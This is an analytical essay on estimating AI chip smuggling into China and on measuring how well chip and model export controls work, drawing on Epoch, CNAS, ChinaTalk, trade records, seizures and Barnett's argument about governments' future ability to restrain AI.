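To estimate chip smuggling, Epoch collected 12 cases from indictments and press investigations. If all the allegations are true, they involve about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly 90 per cent of that. Epoch then discounted the allegations, assuming that reports are about 80 per cent accurate, that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went to China, and that up to 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips did. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about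 86,000 at its sites. Epoch divided the result by an assumed detection rate to allow for undiscovered smuggling. It repeated the calculation many times in a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. The median result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimates the number of chips on sale in China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. It assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when fewer reporters counted them. Each normally sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For 2024, the lowest pair of values gives fewer than 8,000 chips and the highest gives 1.8 million. Epoch also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, and scales up the total to include the rest. Its median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents,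 with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The combined estimate averages the two, with more weight on the diverted chips because indictments give specific quantities. It comes out at 660,000, above the 615,000 midpoint of the two medians, even though the diverted-chip estimate has the lower median. This is because both distributions include some very high values, which pull averages up. For example, if each method were equally likely to give 2, 5 or 20, each would have a median of 5, but the average of two independent results would have a median of 11.

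Averaging also narrows the range to between 290,000 and 1.6 million, because independent errors partly cancel out. But five of the 12 cases are also used as evidence about the dealers, so the errors are not fully independent and the true range may be somewhat wider.

If the estimate of 660,000 is right, smuggled chips supply about a third of the computing power inside China. The share is about a fifth at the bottom of Epoch's range and over half at the top. If researchers also count the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, the central figure falls to less than a quarter. The smuggled share would also be smaller if China has more legal and domestic chips than researchers know of. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data on AI clusters, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems.

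### How the detection rate drives the result

If investigators have confirmed C smuggled chips and detect a share r of all smuggling, the total is

N = C/r

Suppose 130,000 H100-equivalents remain after discounting doubtful allegations, roughly what Epoch's median implies. The table shows the smuggled total at different detection rates, and the share of China's computing power that smuggled chips would supply if legal imports and Chinese factories provided another 1.2 million.

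| Detection rate | Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of computing power in China |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 52% |
| 25% | 520,000 | 30% |
| 33% | 390,000 | 25% |
| 60% | 220,000 | 15% |
| 80% | 160,000 | 12% |

Every row uses the same evidence about the confirmed chips, but the conclusions range from a modest leak to China's largest source of chips. Epoch AI's report gives the 90 per cent range for the detection rate as 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The medians are almost identical, so the discrepancy mainly affects the low estimates.

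Epoch chose a median of 25 per cent partly because studies of other crimes found that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. Tax authorities can audit people at random to learn how much evasion they usually miss, but nobody has done this for exported chips. Chip smuggling may be easier to detect than tax evasion because there are few manufacturers and every chip has a serial number, or it may be harder because the evidence ends up in China.

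Detection rates may also differ between large and small smugglers, which a single overall rate doesn't show. Suppose that investigators find 90 per cent of the chips smuggled in very large schemes and 10 per cent of those smuggled in small ones, and that 110,000 of the confirmed chips came from the large schemes and the other 20,000 from the small ones. The total number smuggled would be about 320,000, and the overall detection rate about 40 per cent. Most of the undiscovered chips would be in small lots, which are of little use for training a large model.

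The detection rate is probably low. CNAS points out that exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, which discourages them from asking where their chips end up. BIS had six export control officers for East, South and South-East Asia, and reportedly only two in-house Mandarin speakers as of May 2024. Researchers traced Western chips in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers recovered the weapons, but nobody can collect smuggled hardware inside China.

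### Why the other estimates are not independent confirmation

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought around 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. It modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in other countries. In the other, smugglers set up a genuine cloud company as a front, order large quantities directly from server makers and send some of the chips on to China.

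The paper also claims that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Its own model doesn't support that much confidence, because a smooth distribution with that median and range gives more than a one in three chance of a total below 100,000.

ChinaTalk estimated that about 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. It added CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, counting each as one H100, to 312,000 from its own simulation for 2025. The simulation had given 240,000 before prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, so one indictment raised the 2025 estimate by 30 per cent.

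The three ranges overlap considerably, but they support each other less than independent estimates would. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch took its assumptions about dealers from CNAS. All three rely heavily on the same few press investigations from 2024. If the reporters happened to meet unusually large dealers, all three estimates are too high.

The choice of unit also matters. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000, while their computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. Computing power grew faster because smugglers moved from older chips to Blackwells.

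Counting only documented sales gives a much smaller number. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that searches public records, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. A single company traded $8.7 million worth in one day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips named in the documents. Such a count can prove that smuggling exists but can't measure its scale.

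### The gap in Malaysian trade records

Customs statistics can provide evidence of smuggling that does not depend on journalists or prosecutors. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of chips along this route.

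Smuggling would explain why the two countries' records differ. An exporter in Malaysia has a reason to disguise a shipment of banned chips, but the buyer breaks no Chinese law by importing them and so has little reason to declare them falsely. In October 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 30 servers, worth about $12.2 million, that had been declared as electrical components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

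The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 140,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the *Financial Times* investigation of 2025, or about 180,000 at the manufacturers' prices in the Supermicro case. Either amount is around a quarter of Epoch's central estimate for all routes, a plausible share for one important route. This comparison supports the general scale of Epoch's estimate, but it can't show whether the true total is 400,000 or 1 million.

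Trade records often disagree for legitimate reasons. Malaysia has large server factories, so China may buy many ordinary servers there. TrendForce (2025) reports that Supermicro's new plant in Johor can ship up to 5,000 server racks a month and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn also assembles racks there. Malaysia's records should include direct sales to China, so the factories alone don't explain the gap. But import statistics usually record where goods were made, while export statistics record where they are going next. If a server made in Johor reached China through Singapore, China could record it as an import from Malaysia and Malaysia could record it as an export to Singapore.

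Goods that only pass through one of Malaysia's free trade zones may not appear as Malaysian exports. Customs officers in the two countries may also classify the same machine differently, one as a complete computer and the other as parts. Broad categories make such mismatches hard to check. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan's exports of "computer systems" to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $3.4 million two years earlier, but that category is wider than AI servers. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and goods shipped in December may arrive in January, but these two differences are far too small to explain a sixfold gap.

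Researchers could test the innocent explanations by comparing Malaysia's server exports to Japan or Germany with those countries' import records. If similar gaps appeared there, smuggling would be a less likely cause of the gap with China. Researchers could also check whether Singapore and Hong Kong recorded enough shipments to China to account for the missing servers.

A change in Malaysian law makes the gap harder to track over time. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). This gave smugglers more reason to make false declarations, so the gap could have widened even if fewer chips were leaving. Malaysia had said in March 2025 that its investigation found no evidence of shipments of advanced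 Nvidia chips (Taipei Times, 2025). That is weak evidence against smuggling, because falsely labelled servers would not have shown up in export records.

### Price, waiting time and effort

Other indicators can be matched to terms in the decision rule, under which people evade a control when their gain exceeds m + w + p(F + R). The price premium is an estimate of m, and the time needed to obtain the goods is an estimate of w. The effort needed to defeat a safeguard can add to either. The detection rate is p, and records of punishment provide evidence about F and R. Together these indicators show how expensive, slow and risky evasion is. Others, such as who goes without the goods, show the control's results.

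The price premium is the easiest measure to collect, since a reporter can ask a dealer for a quote. A high premium may reflect scarcity instead of enforcement, as the break-even price for smugglers shows. A low premium may mean that smuggling is easy or that few people want the product. CNAS reported that smuggled chips in 2024 were not much more expensive than legal ones in the United States, and that buyers waited weeks rather than months. Demand was strong at the time, so these figures suggest that the control was weak. The premium can also be negative, as it is for resold access to Claude.

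Waiting times mislead because dealers and reporters mostly hear from buyers who succeeded. Suppose ten companies order a server, five receive one after two months and the other five give up after a year. The average wait among successful buyers is two months, which makes the control look weak although it stopped half of the companies. Researchers should include people who are still waiting or have given up, and subtract the wait for a legal purchase. If an American company has to wait six months for the same server, a smuggled one that arrives in six weeks involves no extra delay.

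The effort needed to defeat a control, such as the hours an expert takes to find a jailbreak, measures the difficulty only for the first person who succeeds. If an expert spends six hours on a jailbreak and 600 people copy it, that effort comes to 36 seconds per copy. A test also covers only the methods the testers thought of.

### Seizures, detection and punishment

An increase in seizures can mean better policing or more smuggling. Suppose officers seize 100 chips one year and 200 the next. Smugglers may have moved 1,000 chips in both years while the detection rate rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The rate could also have stayed at 10 per cent while the traffic doubled. The traffic could even have fallen by half, to 500 chips, if officers caught 40 per cent of them.

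The Malaysian seizures are ambiguous in this way. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, officers seized 72 servers in June 2026 and 30 in October. They attribute at least five smuggling attempts to one group, with seizures worth over $25 million in total. The seizures show that inspectors can find disguised servers. But if officers are right about the group, losing about $13 million in goods in June did not deter it from trying again in October. The $25 million total is less than 1 per cent of the $3.2 billion trade gap, although the gap covers earlier years and may not all be smuggling.

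Two independent lists of cases would help researchers to estimate the detection rate. Biologists use the same idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one list has n₁ cases, the other has n₂ and m cases appear on both, the total is about

N = n₁n₂/m

If prosecutors know of 40 shipments, journalists know of 30 and ten are on both lists, then prosecutors found a third of the shipments on the journalists' list. If they found the same share of all shipments, there were about 120. The method fails if journalists learn of cases from court papers, because the overlap is then too large and the estimated total too small. Researchers must also recognise when two reports concern the same chips, which Epoch could not do for the *Financial Times* and Supermicro figures.

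Random checks on exported chips would give a better answer. If inspectors asked to see 300 randomly chosen chips and were shown all of them, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent were missing. The result would apply only to chips on the inspectors' register.

The speed of punishment can be measured only in solved cases, and in the first years of a new control those are mostly the quick ones. Suppose that half of all cases take one year to solve and half take four. Two years after the control begins, every solved case will have taken one year, so enforcement will look faster than it is. Later, enforcement can look slower than it is, because old cases coming to court can raise the average even when investigators have become quicker.

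Several cases can also become public at once, which doesn't necessarily mean that smuggling has surged. Federal agents arrested Supermicro's co-founder on 19 March 2026, and BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a second case from the same month, worth $170 million, but the alleged Supermicro scheme had begun years earlier.

Announced fines are a misleading measure of a control's strength when companies never pay them, and they leave out lost permission. After reporters found a 72-chip rack in Shanghai, its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack legally in late 2025, as a sample, and would stop supplying the customer if it confirmed a breach. A count of fines or prison terms would not include that loss of supply.

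### Who goes without, and what they use instead

The number of people a control excludes can also be a misleading measure of its strength, because many of them may not have wanted the product or would have done no harm with it. Researchers therefore need to estimate what share of each kind of user the control excludes.

The total number of chips that get past a control can understate or overstate how badly it failed. The 56 chips in the C4ADS findings are too few to affect China's ability to train large models. But C4ADS reports that most of the universities and institutes that bought them had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. If the aim is to keep chips away from military researchers, these purchases may be a more serious failure than the smuggling of thousands of chips to an online retailer.

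Displacement can make a control look stronger than it is. Suppose a crackdown cuts smuggled computing power by 100 units, but rentals abroad rise by 60 and purchases of Chinese chips by 20. The net reduction is only 20 units, so measuring smuggling alone would overstate the effect fivefold.

The calculation can also understate a control's effect, because other routes may have been growing already. If rentals would have risen by 40 anyway, the crackdown displaced only 20 of the 60, and the net reduction was 60. Route-by-route figures can mislead too, since fewer suspicious shipments from Malaysia might mean that smugglers have given up or that they now use Vietnam or India. Substitutes also differ in quality, so 20 units of Chinese chips may be worth less than 20 units of Nvidia's.

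### Harm avoided

All the indicators so far are substitutes for the quantity that governments care about most, which is

harm avoided = harm without the control − harm with the control

Nobody can observe how much harm would have occurred without the control. Researchers can estimate it with a comparison group, as in the study of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, or with a forecast made before the control began.

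Forecasts can be badly wrong. In October 2023 the researchers who later wrote the CNAS paper gave a 50 per cent chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. Their later median estimate for that year was 140,000, about 11 times as high. Someone who treated the forecast as the normal level of smuggling would have concluded that enforcement had collapsed in 2024, but the forecast may have been too low.

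An estimate of what American controls achieve must also account for Chinese policy. IFP estimated that the January 2026 rule on H200 sales could let into China about four times the AI computing power that Chinese factories could make that year. A stricter American rule would have kept out far less than this amount, because Beijing was already holding back most of the chips. Beijing might also change its rules if Washington did.

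Even a reliable estimate of the missing chips would not measure harm directly. The delay to Chinese developers is a more relevant measure, but most of the measured gap could have other causes. Rare disasters, such as a large cyberattack, may not occur for years whether or not the safeguards work. If a control cut the annual chance of a disaster from 5 to 2 per cent, the chance of five years without one would rise from 77 to 90 per cent. Five such years would therefore be weak evidence that the control had helped.

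### The cases compared

| Case | Main channel | Who is stopped | Who is not | Best indicator | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chip exports to China | Price | Developers that need thousands of chips on a limited budget | Well-funded buyers of a few servers | Quantity smuggled, together with price | Fair on price, poor on quantity |
| Inspections and prosecutions | Enforcement risk | Established firms with licences and assets to lose | Shell companies and people out of reach of American courts | Share of randomly chosen chips that are missing | Poor, because nobody knows how many smugglers escape |
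| Limit on renting chips abroad | Monitoring | Chinese companies that need one very large foreign cluster | Companies that split smaller jobs among operators | Total chips rented worldwide by Chinese companies | Poor so far, because the rule began in November 2026 |
| Licensed chip sales | Permission | Companies that lack approval from either government | Approved buyers, and users to whom they might pass chips on | Chips delivered to known users | Good on approvals, poor on deliveries and final use |
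| Effect of chip controls on Chinese AI developers | Delay | Developers planning the largest training runs | Developers of smaller models, or with stockpiled or rented chips | Lag in months, compared with the likely lag without controls | Good on the lag, poor on its cause |
| Blocking models by country | Delay | Casual users and firms with confidential data | Users willing to deal with resellers or use a VPN | Change in use after a sudden block | Good for Italy, poor for China |
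| June 2026 order on Claude | Permission | All of Fable 5's customers, including Americans | Users content with another model | Access lost by each group, and how fast | Good on what Anthropic did, but only one case |
| Safeguards and vetted access | Delay | Novices without a ready-made jailbreak | Experts, and users of capable open-weight models | Expert hours, and months until open-weight models catch up | Fair, with some independent tests |

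The evidence is best where a control began suddenly and affected people whom researchers could observe, as in Italy, or where a single company had to act in public, as Anthropic did. It is worst for the people with most reason to hide, so the effects of controls on law-abiding companies tend to be well documented, while the evidence on smugglers consists of anecdotes and estimates with wide ranges. A government that funded only measures with good evidence might therefore neglect those aimed at the most dangerous actors.

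The table also shows why ranking the controls on a single scale would not be very useful. The June order had by far the quickest and most complete effect, but it mostly excluded people who posed no danger. Hundreds of thousands of chips get past the chip ban, yet it may still have done more to slow China's largest training runs.

### Measuring change over time

A control that works now may not work in five years. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they need to. Barnett considers an international agreement to prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power. Under it, governments would move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that could make the limit ineffective.

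Barnett describes 15 developments that could make an agreement to restrict AI harder or impossible. Some concern hardware, such as chips spreading to places where nobody can track them. Others make a limit on training less effective, produce a model so dangerous that people have to be stopped from running it, or weaken political support for restraint. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates six as difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips, and four as reversible, such as states' refusal to accept inspections.

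The argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. By his figures, developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but a user can run it on a few. A government could therefore monitor the large clusters needed for training, but would have to find far smaller ones to stop people from using a dangerous model once it existed. Deleting the model would not guarantee that its use had ended, because its weights fit on an ordinary storage device (about one terabyte for the largest open models) and no one can prove that every copy is gone.

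Barnett cites estimates suggesting that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needed 1,000 times the permitted computing power would come within the limit in about six years at the slowest rate and about 20 months at the fastest.

For smuggling, Barnett's argument is a reason to measure the absolute number of untracked chips as well as their share. Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents were only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but they roughly equalled what the American developer xAI had at the time. If smuggling stopped and the world's supply doubled, the share would halve, but the same chips would remain in unknown hands until they broke down or became obsolete. Their location matters too, because they are less dangerous scattered among hundreds of owners than they would be in one cluster.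 Better methods for training across distant sites would make scattering less of a protection.

Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will prove too dangerous to release. He concludes that governments should act early, since they might not recognise a point of no return until they had passed it. This is a good reason for cheap precautions, such as recording who owns chips. It is a weaker reason for expensive ones, because the same uncertainty could justify acting early against almost any trend, and he does not estimate how likely each development is. Some trends also help governments. A few factories still make nearly all advanced chips, most computing power is in large data centres, and location checks are becoming practical.

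His recommendations also conflict with current American policy. He would limit small buyers' chip purchases and encourage them to rent computing power instead, because a few large data centres are easier to track. The November 2026 rule makes renting harder for Chinese companies. If some of them turn to smugglers, China may get less computing power this year while the number of chips that nobody can monitor grows. A government that measured only China's total computing power would count the rule as a success and miss the increase in unmonitored chips.

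Change over time is a useful test of any partial control, if researchers measure it the same way each time. By Epoch's estimates, the computing power smuggled into China tripled between 2024 and 2025. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so smuggling grew only slightly faster than the market. This suggests the ban became a little leakier in 2025, although the uncertainty in both smuggling estimates is much larger than the difference between 2.5 and 3. Comparing CNAS's figure for 2024 with Epoch's for 2025 would be misleading, because part of any change would come from the switch in methods.

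A comparable estimate for 2026 would show whether the arrests and tighter rules reduced smuggling or only made it more expensive. An estimate for 2027 will be harder to interpret. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post. If smuggling through those countries falls in 2027, researchers will have to separate the effect of better enforcement from that of having fewer servers to divert.
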